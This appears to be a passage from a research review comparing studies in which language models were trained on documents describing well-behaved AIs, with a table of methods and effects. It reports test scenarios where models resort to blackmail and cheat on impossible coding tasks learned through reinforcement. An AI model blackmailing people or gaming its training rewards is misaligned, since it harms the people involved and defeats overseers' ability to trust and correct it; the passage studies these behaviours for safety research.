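The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | What the documents described | Training that followed | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's spec, with reasons | Examples that fit the spec | Large for Qwen2.5, smaller for Qwen3 |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, admirable AIs | General examples, then rewards for harmlessness | Large and lasting |
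| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Conversations showing the traits | Gains in most tests |
| Baines and colleagues | A fictional dispatcher's charter | Ambiguous examples or rewards | Large with examples, small with rewards |
| OpenAI | Fictional AIs that behave well | Rewards for mathematics and coding | Small, and mostly near the documents' subject |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI says its 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues used only 41 million in their agentic misalignment experiments. Baines and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 190 million tokens to a billion.

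The content of the documents may explain more. A spec describes how this particular model should act and why, whereas a film plot about another AI leaves it unclear whether the story applies to this model. Yet the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used were also about fictional AIs, and they reduced misbehaviour. The texts that OpenAI used likewise included the AI's reasons for avoiding the bad option. Differences in quality could matter too, since Google DeepMind took a long time to write documents that worked.

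Differences in the later training are the most plausible reason the documents helped more in some cases than in others. Where they helped most, the examples or rewards that followed either supported the same goal or left it open. In Anthropic's experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the behaviour the constitution describes. OpenAI's rewards for correct mathematics and code had little connection with the content of the documents, and training on them could gradually displace what the model had learned from that content. But later training can't be the whole explanation, because the dispatch rewards were as compatible with the charter as the dispatch examples were, and the documents had less effect under the rewards.

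Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues measured success largely on blackmail and similar scenarios. OpenAI's researchers ran seven conversation tests, and a blackmail scenario was one of the two where the kind of document made a difference. The model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better there than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and both did substantially better than the control. The three companies' results are therefore consistent on blackmail. OpenAI's negative findings come mostly from other tests, such as the impossible coding tasks, where a model's habits from reinforcement learning conflict directly with what it has read. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that encourage it.
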